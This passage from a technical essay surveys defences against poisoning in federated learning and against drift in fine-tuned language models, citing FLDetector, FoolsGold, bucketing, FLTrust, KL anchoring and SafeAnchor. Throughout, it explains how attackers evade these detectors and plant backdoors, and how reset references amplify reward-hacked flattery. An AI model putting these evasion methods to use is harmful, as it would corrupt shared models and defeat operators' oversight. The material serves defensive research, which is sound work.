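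Allen-Zhu and colleagues also describe a version that readmits every participant at regular intervals. In their test, it kept its accuracy under the within-variance attack. This version lets a machine that failed temporarily return, and it allows honest and Byzantine participants to swap identities between windows. With the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, only about one honest participant in a thousand would be excluded at any time.

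Readmitting excluded participants gives little extra help to a patient attacker, who can avoid exclusion altogether. The limit for the 1,000-round window is 126σ. An attacker who pushes by 1σ a round contributes 126σ in 126 rounds and then crosses the limit. One who pushes by 0.126σ a round contributes the same amount over the whole window without crossing it. Permanent exclusion stops the first attacker but leaves the second free to repeat the attack in every window. With readmission, the first attacker can do at most as much damage as the second already could.

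Karimireddy and colleagues also warn that resetting makes the result sensitive to the operator's settings. In the table, for example, shortening the window from 10,000 rounds to 100 makes the largest hidden push ten times as big.

### Predicting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each participant with its own past. They start from the fact that an honest participant's gradient changes only because the model has changed. The server can therefore predict it from the previous one:

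$$\hat g_{t,i} = g_{t-1,i} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The matrix $\hat H_t$ estimates how gradients change as the parameters move. The server computes this estimate from the last ten rounds and uses it for every participant. For each participant, the server measures the distance between the predicted update and the one received, divides it by the total for all participants, and averages over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the participants into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

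In the first tests, with 28% of participants malicious and the median as the aggregation rule, the detector cut the within-variance backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 1.8%. On handwriting from 300 people, it found every attacker in every test, but it also wrongly flagged up to 20% of the honest writers, or about 43 of 216. When combined with plain averaging, it sometimes missed attackers. In one test on digits, it missed 11% of the 28 attackers, and those few still made the backdoor work 99.6% of the time.

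An attacker that sends the same vector $a$ every round defeats the prediction, because it looks more consistent than the honest participants do. The server predicts $a + \hat H_t(w_t - w_{t-1})$, so the error is only the correction for the model's movement, which becomes very small as training settles. An honest participant that samples its data has fresh noise in each gradient, so its error is about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ per parameter even if $\hat H_t$ is perfect. With a curvature of 0.1, a model movement of 0.1 and σ = 1, the attacker's error is 0.01 and the honest participant's is about 1.4.

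Xie and colleagues attribute PoisonedFL's success against FLDetector to the attack's fixed direction. Their results also show that the detector can increase error. On handwritten digits under the Min-Max attack, the median alone kept the error at 8.5%, but with FLDetector the error was 95.2%. The detector probably removed honest participants and left the attackers in control of the model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that honest participants have lower expected scores than attackers, but only if everyone's data come from the same distribution and attackers simply reverse their gradients. The printed proof seems to contain a mistake. It compares the attacker's reversed gradient with a prediction made from an unreversed one. The theorem assumes that the attacker reverses every gradient, so both should be reversed, and the largest terms would then cancel. The remaining gap shrinks as the model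 changes more slowly.

### Looking for participants who agree too closely

Attackers who share a goal tend to push in the same direction, and FoolsGold treats that agreement as the warning sign. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, designed it against sybils, which are many accounts under one person's control. The server adds up all of a participant's past updates into a vector $H_i$ and measures the angle between every pair of these vectors:

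$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A participant's initial weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else. The server then adjusts the weights to spare honest participants who resemble an attacker. It also pushes weights near 0 or 1 further towards those extremes. The method doesn't require excluding anyone outright or knowing how many attackers there are.

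The accumulated history makes a shared push visible. Suppose two attackers add the same small shift of 0.1σ to every parameter and their noise is independent. If we ignore the honest part of their gradients, the expected similarity between their histories after $T$ rounds is roughly $0.01T/(1+0.01T)$, which is 0.01 after one round, 0.5 after 100 and 0.91 after 1,000.

Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold stopped most coordinated attacks, including one with 990 fake accounts against ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by how similar their updates are to each other. They fixed that by adding a variant of Krum. Most of the experiments, however, compared only participants' current updates and ignored their history. History helped in a separate test with very noisy updates, but that test covered only one attack on simple digit recognition.

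Colluders can also disguise their agreement. One account can add a random vector to its update while another subtracts it, which makes the updates look different without changing their sum. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. A group can also calculate how similar its own updates are and send harmful ones only when the similarity is below a chosen threshold. In Fung and colleagues' digit test, two accounts went undetected if they kept this threshold below about 0.27. If such accounts attack a quarter of the time, the attacker needs four times as many of them, and with enough accounts the attack succeeds.

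### When honest people differ for good

All of these defences work best when honest participants differ only by chance or, for FoolsGold, when each differs in a different way. Groups that share a lasting difference, like the dialect speakers mentioned earlier, are the hardest to handle. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people who use a phone keyboard are nurses, and one parameter controls how readily the model suggests "obs", short for "observations", after "check", a suggestion most people never need. On this parameter, the nurses' gradients differ from everyone else's by an average of 0.3σ, always in the same direction.

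After 400 rounds, the difference adds up to 120σ for each nurse, compared with noise of 20σ. A server that sums gradients and excludes participants who deviate by more than four standard deviations would exclude the nurses if it checked only this parameter. Over a longer period, FoolsGold would reduce the nurses' weight because their updates resemble one another, provided the difference affected enough of the parameters it compares. FLDetector would probably keep the nurses because their updates are predictable.

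If the nurses were replaced with 60 fake accounts that drew ordinary honest gradients and added the same 0.3σ, the accounts' records would follow exactly the same distribution as the nurses'. Any server that judges participants by their updates would therefore treat the two groups alike, however much data it collected and however it analysed them.

In the earlier example of 60 infiltrators who imitated rare honest reports, tracking participants by name solved the problem because different honest participants were unusual at different times. Here the same honest participants are unusual every time. Ignoring noise, we can calculate how much unavoidable error this causes. Let a fraction $\delta$ of participants report $\mu x - b$ and the rest report $\mu x$.

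- If everyone is honest, the true gradient is $\mu x - \delta b$, and the best value of $x$ is $\delta b/\mu$.
- If the unusual group is Byzantine, the true gradient is $\mu x$, and the best value is 0.

The two gradients differ by $\delta b$ wherever the server stops, so the true gradient is at least $\delta b/2$ in one of the two cases. With $\delta$ = 0.06, $b$ = 0.3 and $\mu$ = 0.01, the best values are 1.8 and 0, so the server's result must be at least 0.9 away from the best value in one case.

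Researchers call lasting differences of this kind heterogeneity and measure them by $\zeta^2$, the average squared distance between an honest participant's expected gradient and the honest mean. In the all-honest case, $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)b^2$. Squaring $\delta b/2$ and substituting gives

$$\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2 b^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

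in at least one of the two cases. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a lower bound of the same form, proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, for every algorithm, including those that keep records. The number of rounds doesn't appear in it, and neither does the number of participants.

Worker momentum can't reduce this term, because a running average keeps a lasting difference at full size, as it does a steady push. After a while, the variance among honest averages is

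$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 + \zeta^2$$

With $\sigma^2$ = 1 and $\zeta^2$ = 0.25, this falls from 1.25 without momentum to 0.30 at β = 0.9 and 0.255 at β = 0.99. Neither averaging over more rounds nor using larger batches can bring it below 0.25.

The bound has an exception when the model is large enough to suit everyone. Some setting of its parameters then makes every honest participant's gradient zero, and the differences between honest gradients vanish as training approaches that setting. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach the exact optimum in this case despite Byzantine participants, if there are few enough of them. For example, a larger keyboard model might learn to suggest "obs" only in messages that mention a ward or a patient, so that updates from nurses and other users would no longer conflict. But a group that wants a different answer to the same input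 would still conflict with the rest.

Otherwise the server needs information that the updates don't contain. A hospital could confirm that the accounts belong to its staff, or the operator could test the model on messages that nurses have agreed to share. Either check would help separate the nurses from the fake accounts, though a nurse's phone could still carry malware.

### Mixing updates before judging them

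Lasting differences between participants can make robust rules ignore rare data even when nobody attacks, as skewed noise did in the earlier test on digits. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier with 20 honest participants who held different digits, some far more common than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum reached 89.9% and the median 80.4%. When the same participants held random samples of the data, Krum and the median both reached almost 98%.

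An attacker can exploit this without forging any data. In the mimic attack, every Byzantine participant copies the same honest participant, who then counts several times. With five attackers among 25 participants holding different data, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, while plain averaging reached 92.7%. Each copy has the same honest record as the original, so a server that keeps summed gradients can't exclude the copies without excluding the original. FoolsGold's formula would give exact copies a similarity of 1 with the original, so the original would lose its weight too.

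Karimireddy and colleagues propose a fix called bucketing. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies the median, Krum or another rule to the averages. For example, suppose 51 participants report +1 and 50 report −1. The mean is about 0.01, but the median is +1. With buckets of two, about half the buckets contain one of each and average 0, so the median of the bucket averages is normally 0.

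Bucketing reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$. But one Byzantine participant can spoil a whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can also grow by a factor of $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest bucket size that keeps the spoiled share within what the rule can tolerate. They prove that, with this bucket size, Krum and the geometric median match the best possible single-round error up to a constant factor. That error is $\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ includes the lasting differences between honest participants.

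In the nurses' example, this trade-off leaves no suitable bucket size, because buckets large enough for the median to reflect the nurses are too large to be safe from attackers. A server that plans for 60 Byzantine participants among 1,000 can use buckets of eight at most, which gives 125 buckets, of which up to 60, just under half, may be spoiled. But about 61% of buckets of eight contain no nurse, so without noise the median still excludes them completely. With buckets of 20, the median bucket would contain one nurse and shift the result by 0.05b, close to the correct 0.06b, but 60 attackers could spoil all 50 buckets.

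*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing also depends on luck, because some shuffles don't make honest inputs more alike, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. In the paper's tests, this consistently estimated the honest mean more accurately than bucketing did, though it is still subject to the lower bound.

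### What a record requires

A record is useful only if it belongs to the same participant throughout. An attacker who opens a new account starts with a clean record, and the limit of 126σ in the earlier example applies to each account separately. A hundred accounts, used one after another, can contribute a total of 12,600σ before the server excludes the last one. The harm an attacker can do then depends on the price of an account.

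Operators can make new accounts harder to open by registering people in advance, as Karimireddy and colleagues suggest in their earlier work, or by tying each account to a secret key built into a real phone. Fung and colleagues mention both such keys and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated accounts) but assume that the attacker can get past them. Neither registration nor a key helps once malware controls a genuine phone whose owner has passed every check.

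Large services also collect evidence about each participant very slowly. It takes about 180 reports for a push of 0.3σ per report to add up to four standard deviations of the accumulated noise, and a phone that takes part once every 10,000 rounds would need about 1.8 million rounds to send that many. Storage is also a constraint. One summed gradient for a million-parameter model takes up about 4 megabytes, so ten million phones would need 40 terabytes. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, a single participant's record would need 28 gigabytes.

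Secure aggregation removes the record altogether. In a common form, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number for every parameter, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. If two phones have values of 3 and 5 and share the number 100, the server receives 103 and −95. It can calculate the correct total of 8 but cannot work out either value. With thousands of phones, the random numbers hide every individual update in the same way and still cancel in the total.

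Allen-Zhu's sums, FLDetector's predictions and FoolsGold's comparisons all require the individual values. Fung and colleagues say that FoolsGold can't be used with secure aggregation. Bucketing requires only the average of each bucket, so an operator could in principle run secure aggregation inside every bucket, though this would reveal totals for smaller groups. The server can still record which phones took part and how often.

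### Limiting what anyone can contribute in total

A record of participation is enough to enforce a lifetime cap, which limits a participant's influence without judging its updates. Suppose the server clips every update to length $M$, averages $n$ updates in each round and lets each participant take part at most $K$ times. One update can move the model by at most $\eta M/n$, where η is the learning rate. By the triangle inequality, $f$ Byzantine participants can therefore contribute at most

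$$\frac{\eta\, f K M}{n}$$

over the whole of training. The number of rounds has dropped out of the formula, so patience no longer helps. (This bounds their direct contribution under averaging. A push can also change the gradients that honest participants compute later.)

If 10,000 corrupted phones can each take part ten times, and each round has 1,000 participants, the bound is $100\eta M$. This is as far as the model could move in 100 rounds if every participant sent an update of the maximum length in the same direction. Without a limit on how often a phone can take part, the same phones could in principle fill every place in every round.

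Once the attackers have used up their turns, honest training can begin to undo the damage. In a bowl-shaped loss with a learning rate of 0.1, halving the displacement takes about 69 rounds at a curvature of 0.1, about 690 at 0.01, and about 69,000 in a very flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001.

The cap mainly restrains participants who appear unusually often. If ten million phones take ordinary turns in groups of 1,000, each takes part about ten times in 100,000 rounds, so a cap of ten doesn't restrict attackers who appear at the normal rate. After that, everyone has used up their turns, and the operator must stop training, find new participants or grant more turns to everyone, including the attackers.

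A product that keeps training indefinitely is therefore more likely to need a waiting period than a lifetime cap. If a participant must wait $b$ rounds between turns, it can take part about $T/b$ times in $T$ rounds, which limits the attackers' combined push to roughly

$$\frac{\eta\, f M}{n}\cdot\frac{T}{b}$$

This bound grows with time, but doubling the waiting period halves it.

Google uses waiting periods of this kind in training language models for its Gboard keyboard. After a phone contributes, a timer on the device keeps it out of training for a set time. The wait is meant to protect privacy, because a given amount of noise hides a person's data better when that person contributes less often. The timer would be a weak defence against attackers, because a hacked or emulated phone can ignore it. For the server to enforce the limit, it would have to recognise returning phones, which requires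 the kind of stable identifier that designers try to avoid for privacy reasons.

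## Holding a model near a fixed checkpoint

Unlike records and caps, anchoring doesn't require the server to recognise returning participants. The operator saves one version of the model, usually one that has passed thorough testing, and makes training resist movement away from it. This resistance applies to drift from any cause, whether an attacker, a faulty reward or ordinary forgetting, but also to changes the operator wants.

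### A constant pull against a constant push

The simplest anchor adds a penalty to the loss, based on the squared distance between the current parameters $w$ and the saved ones $w_0$:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda(w-w_0)$, so in each round the penalty moves the model back toward the anchor by a fixed fraction, $\eta\lambda$, of the distance between them.

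In the earlier example, the push moves a parameter by 0.01 a round, or 10 units in 1,000 rounds if nothing resists. At the same learning rate of 0.1, a penalty with λ = 0.2 adds a pull of 2% a round. If the anchor's value is $a$, the parameter then follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.01 - 0.02\,(x_t - a)$$

$a$ starts at 0 and rises until the pull equals the push, at $a = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. It then stays there however long training lasts.

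This limit holds only if the anchor stays fixed. Suppose the operator replaces the anchor with the current model every 100 rounds. The parameter moves 0.43 units in the first 100 rounds, and nothing then pulls it back because the new anchor includes that movement. After ten such periods, the parameter is 4.3 units from where it started.

| Anchor | Distance after 1,000 rounds | Distance after 10,000 rounds |
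|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| Replaced every 10 rounds | 9.1 | 91 |
| Replaced every 100 rounds | 4.3 | 43 |
| Replaced every 500 rounds | 1.0 | 10 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A moving anchor therefore slows drift without limiting it.

Honest training also pulls the parameter back, and its pull adds to the anchor's. For a direction with curvature μ, the resting point becomes 0.1/(μ + λ). The anchor lowers it from 10 to 0.48 at μ = 0.01, and from 1,000 to 0.5 in a very flat direction with μ = 0.0001. The anchor therefore reduces drift most in flat directions.

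The anchor also blocks the most learning when μ is small. If nobody pushes the model but users' needs change, so that the best value moves from 0 to 5, the model settles at 5μ/(μ + λ). That is 1.7 at μ = 0.1 and 0.24 at μ = 0.01. A weaker anchor would allow more of the wanted change and more of the drift.

Elastic weight consolidation reduces this cost by pulling hard only on parameters that matter for the behaviour the operator wants to keep:

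$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(w_j - w_{0,j})^2$$

The importance $F_j$ is the average squared slope, with respect to parameter $j$, of the log-probability that the model gives to the right answers on a set of protected examples. With the same push, λ = 0.2 and no pull from honest training, a parameter with an importance of 1 stops 0.5 from the checkpoint, while one with an importance of 0.01 stops 50 away. This freedom to move less important parameters lets the model learn new tasks, but it can also let the model learn a backdoor. Parameters that affect only inputs missing from the protected examples, such as photographs with a bright square in the corner, have an importance close to zero, so they can move almost freely.

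An operator can also get a similar effect without changing the loss, by averaging the model's weights with the anchor's:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,w_0$$

Averaging with the checkpoint after every round, with α = 0.02, holds the parameter at 0.49, almost exactly where the penalty does. Averaging once at the end with α = 0.5 would cut a drift of 10 to 5, but would also undo half of every wanted change in the parameters.

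Projection protects only certain directions. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the operator replaces each gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g$$

For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the first axis is protected, the model moves along (0, 4). Projection prevents movement along the protected directions but doesn't reverse earlier movement.

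### Anchoring outputs

Developers of language models more often penalise changes in what the model says. In reinforcement learning, training then maximises

$$\text{reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the current model gives reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, and β now stands for the strength of the penalty. If the reference model chooses between two replies equally often and the new model chooses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is usually a fixed model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run.

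The penalty also reduces drift in ordinary fine-tuning. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on worked examples of maths and programming. They made 112 comparisons with the original models, covering refusals, truthfulness, bias and other behaviour. The average change was 4.68 percentage points without a penalty and 2.29 points with the strongest penalty they tried.

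Some of the changes the penalty prevented were improvements. In a related test of four models without a penalty, 28 of 60 measures improved and 30 worsened. The penalty depends only on distance from the reference, so it discourages both kinds of change.

Replay is another way to anchor outputs, by mixing a fixed set of old examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of using these examples, which they combined in a single loss:

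$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$ trains the model to give supplied answers to the old prompts, refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the mean squared difference between the model's scores for each possible next word and those of the frozen original. Only $L_{\text{match}}$ anchors the model to a checkpoint, because the supplied answers can differ from what the original would have said.

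One study trained Mistral-7B on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding 500 replay examples to every 5,000 new ones. Training on the supplied answers lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by an average of 51.1 percentage points relative to the original model. But it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that looked dangerous by 53.4 points. Training the model to match the original's scores instead changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points.

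These figures also show that an anchor preserves faults. The first rate fell by 51.1 points, so the original model must have complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Matching the original preserved most of that compliance. Operators should therefore correct a model's known faults before anchoring to it.

### Why developers replace the reference on purpose

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths, code and puzzles for much longer than usual. They found that the divergence penalty could dominate the loss, so that the model hardly changed. From time to time, usually when test scores stopped improving or fell, they reset the reference to a recent version of the model and restarted the optimiser, clearing its running averages of past gradients. The model then started improving again. The final model scored 14.7 percentage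 points higher than the starting model on maths and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles.

The risk for slow drift follows from a calculation by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If training fully converges between resets, the model after $k$ stages is

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,k R(y)/\beta}$$

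where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $R$ the reward. This is the same result as training once with a fixed reference and a penalty of only β/k. Ten stages at full strength leave the model as free to move as a single stage at a tenth of the strength.

Suppose the original model gives a flattering reply 10% of the time, and the reward is mistakenly higher by β for flattering replies. Each stage makes the odds of flattery $e$ (about 2.7) times those of the reference model. With a fixed reference, flattery rises to 23% and stays there. If the reference is reset to the latest model after each stage, flattery reaches 45% after two stages, 69% after three and 94% after five.

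In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, resets nevertheless often gave better results than a fixed reference. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using an imperfect reward model, and judged the summaries with a stronger one. With a reset every 200 steps, a model with 1 billion parameters beat human-written summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed reference. Weakening the penalty alone did not match this. The researchers think that long training between resets moves the model to regions where small changes in its replies barely affect the reward, and where the reward model makes fewer mistakes. The benefit was less consistent for general instructions. With the largest model they tried, the fixed reference did better, at 52.8% against 49.2%.

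These tests measured how well the models did the task they were trained on. They did not check whether behaviour outside the task, such as refusing harmful requests, drifted further with resets.

Some recent training methods drop the penalty, which is safest when a program can check every answer. Dropping it can fail badly when the reward comes from another language model. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths, with a small language model as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Their own alternative, which penalises steep gradients and uses no reference model, reached 67.8%.

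*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) proposes a reference model that adapts continuously. It makes minimal corrections to the current model's replies, and training keeps the current model close to the corrected versions. The constraint tightens when replies get worse and loosens when they improve. This gave higher rewards and stable training even when the model had moved far from the reference. But the constraint responds to faults in individual replies, so it would probably do little to stop a gradual change in the model's opinions or factual claims if every reply stayed fluent.

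### SafeAnchor

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines projection, a divergence penalty and replay to protect language models that learn one specialist field after another. It trains the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

Before training on the first field, the method uses 500 examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones to find the directions in which small parameter changes most affect those answers. In each layer, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the effect, among more than 100,000 trainable numbers. During training, the method removes most of the new task's gradient along these directions:

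$$\hat g = g - (1-\alpha_i)\,VV^\top g$$

The fraction $\alpha_i$ is zero in the layers that matter most for safety and larger elsewhere, so that protection interferes as little as possible with learning.

The loss also includes a divergence penalty, averaged over the set $D$ of safety examples:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{t-1}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\Vert\,p_t(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)$$

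Here $p_t$ is the current model and $p_{t-1}$ is the model after the previous field. After each field, a monitor tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original model's rate, the model trains for another 200 steps on a mixture that includes the safety examples. The method then recalculates the protected directions and merges them with the old ones.

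Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming, with 5,000 examples from each field, and repeated every run five times. Their safety score is the average of three percentages, which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are of social bias.

| Method | Safety | Performance in the three fields |
|---|---|---|
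| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA (separate directions for each field) | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Vaccine (hardens the model in advance) | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| Safe LoRA (projection after training) | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad (removes gradients that conflict with safety) | 67.4 | 59.2 |
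| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Results on Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar. Safety fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with plain fine-tuning. Changing the order of the fields made little difference. When attackers added specially optimised text to harmful requests, the Llama model trained with SafeAnchor still refused 78.4% of them, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad.

Projection provided most of the protection. Adding strict projection to plain fine-tuning raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered performance in the three fields from 62.7 to 58.3. Relaxing the projection in the less important layers raised safety to 82.4 and performance to 60.8. The divergence penalty then added 1.3 points of safety, and the monitor added 1.5.

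Guo and colleagues also trained the Llama model on two more fields, finance and science.

| After training on | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 67.4 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 54.3 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor slowed the decline to about two points per field but didn't stop it. If the decline continued at that rate, the model would lose half its safety score after about 23 fields, though nobody has tested a sequence that long.

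The choice of reference may explain part of this. The divergence penalty compares the model with the version from just before the current field, so it does not measure drift from earlier fields. Only the monitor compares the model with the original. Replacing $p_{t-1}$ with the original in the formula would be easy, but the tests of individual components did not include this change. The gain might be small, since the penalty itself added so little.

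Updating the reference did help with the protected directions. SafeAnchor's safety score after three fields was 85.2 when the directions were recalculated after each field and 80.1 when they weren't. As the model changes, its refusals come to depend on different directions, so a list made from the original model goes out of date.

The monitor compares the model with the original, so it should have limited the total decline. A 5% tolerance on the overall score would have set the limit at 86.8. The average was already below that after the third field, but the monitor had triggered extra training at that stage in only two of five runs. This may be because the monitor checks only refusals, while the overall score also includes truthfulness and bias. But the paper's appendix calculates the limit from the overall score, so it isn't clear whether the monitor used that score or refusals alone.

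The safety score also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which rose sharply when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on supplied answers. SafeAnchor's scores in the three fields and on a conversation test suggest that it didn't make the model refuse everything, but they don't rule out a smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests.

### A trusted dataset as an anchor for aggregation

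In federated learning, an operator can anchor the aggregation rule to a small dataset of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect about 100 clean examples, for instance by paying people to label them. In each round, the server computes its own update $g_0$ from these examples and gives every participant a trust score based on the angle between $g_0$ and the participant's update $g_i$:

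$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

It then scales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points away from the server's own update, $g_0$, and limits every update to the length of $g_0$. On handwritten digits, the error stayed at 4% even when 60% of the participants colluded in an attack designed against it.

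Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can be from the best one, which holds for any number of malicious participants. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and clean examples drawn from the same distribution as everyone else's. The limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of clean examples, so with a million parameters and 100 examples it is too loose to guarantee much.

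FLTrust keeps its clean examples fixed, but the server recomputes $g_0$ from the current model each round, so it counteracts only drift that makes the model worse on those examples. Suppose an attacker estimates $g_0$ and sends an update of length 1 with a component of 0.6 along $g_0$ and 0.8 in a perpendicular direction. The update's trust score is 0.6. In a test of federated fine-tuning in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), honest participants averaged only 0.38 to 0.43 because their updates are noisy. One such attacker among ten participants would therefore get about 14% of the total weight, more than an equal share of 10%, and could push in the perpendicular direction every round. If that direction affects only inputs missing from the clean examples, $g_0$ would never counteract the resulting drift.

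The attackers in that test were less careful and averaged trust scores of 0.16 to 0.29. FLTrust still never excluded any of them outright, and it slowed their backdoor but did not eliminate it. PoisonedFL, the constant-direction attack by Xie and colleagues, also got past FLTrust.

The clean examples also have to be representative. Using shopping records, Mouri and colleagues found that as the server's examples over-represented one class more heavily, accuracy without an attack fell and attacks did more damage. For a keyboard app, examples typed by the company's own staff might contain nothing a nurse would write, so nurses could get lower trust scores than other users.

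### A small share of stable data

Data can also act as an anchor when a model changes the world it learns from. A video site's predictions decide which videos people see, for example, and so affect the viewing times that the next model learns to predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this loop under the assumption that the average outcome is $\alpha f^* + \beta f_t$. Here $f^*$ is a stable signal, such as the quality of each video, $f_t$ is the current model's prediction, and α and β measure their influence. If each round fits the new data perfectly, with a penalty of strength $c$ on large predictions, the next model is

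$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+c}$$

If quality contributes 10% and the model's own influence 90%, retraining settles on quality even without a penalty. Each round leaves 90% of the previous round's error, so a tenth of the original error remains after about 22 rounds.

If β is 2 and there is no penalty, the error doubles every round. With a penalty of $c$ = 4, each round reduces the error to 40% of its previous size, and the predictions settle at a thirtieth of $f^*$. The model then ranks videos correctly by quality but predicts viewing times that are far too low. Hardt's result for strong feedback therefore applies to the direction of the signal but not its size.

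This penalty pulls predictions towards zero. If it pulled them towards a saved model $f_0$ instead, the same calculation would give a resting point of

$$\frac{\alpha f^* + c f_0}{1+c-\beta}$$

With 10% quality, 90% model influence and $c$ = 1, the result is about 9% quality and 91% old model. Anchoring to the checkpoint would therefore preserve any mistakes in the old model almost in full, however many rounds followed, whereas stable data corrects such mistakes.

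Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text written by earlier versions of themselves. If a share $p$ of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the difference between the model's next-word probabilities $P_t$ and the real ones $P^*$ shrinks steadily:

$$P_t - P^* = (1-p)^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

With 2% real data, about 13% of the original difference remains after 100 rounds. Hardt's equation doesn't include an attacker or faulty reward, but if a steady push of 0.01 a round were added, the drift would level off at 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, the same as with a 2% pull towards a fixed checkpoint. Unlike a fixed checkpoint, fresh real data can also reflect changes in the world.

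Keeping all the old generated text in the training set makes recovery much slower. If 2% of each round's additions are real and nothing is thrown away, almost nine-tenths of the original difference remains after 1,000 rounds. Keeping all past data slowed attacks on the detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied, and here it slows the correction in the same way.

These theorems assume a learner that has unlimited data and matches its training distribution exactly in every round. They also assume that the model does not influence the real data, which is hard to ensure when the web is full of machine-written text or a product's users have adapted to the model. An attacker who could contribute to the supposedly real data would shift $P^*$, and retraining would then converge on the wrong target.

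### Small distances and large changes in behaviour

An anchor limits only the distance that its penalty measures. A limit of 1 on the distance between weights allows a million parameters to move by 0.001 each, or one parameter to move by 1. These two changes can affect the model's behavior very differently.

A divergence penalty comes closer to measuring behaviour, but it averages over prompts. Suppose a model's probability of giving a false answer when a certain phrase appears rises from 0.1% to 99%. The divergence on those prompts is large, about 6.8, but if the phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, the change adds only 0.0000068 to the average, so the penalty does little to prevent it. If the phrase never occurs in the prompts used to compute the penalty, the change adds nothing.

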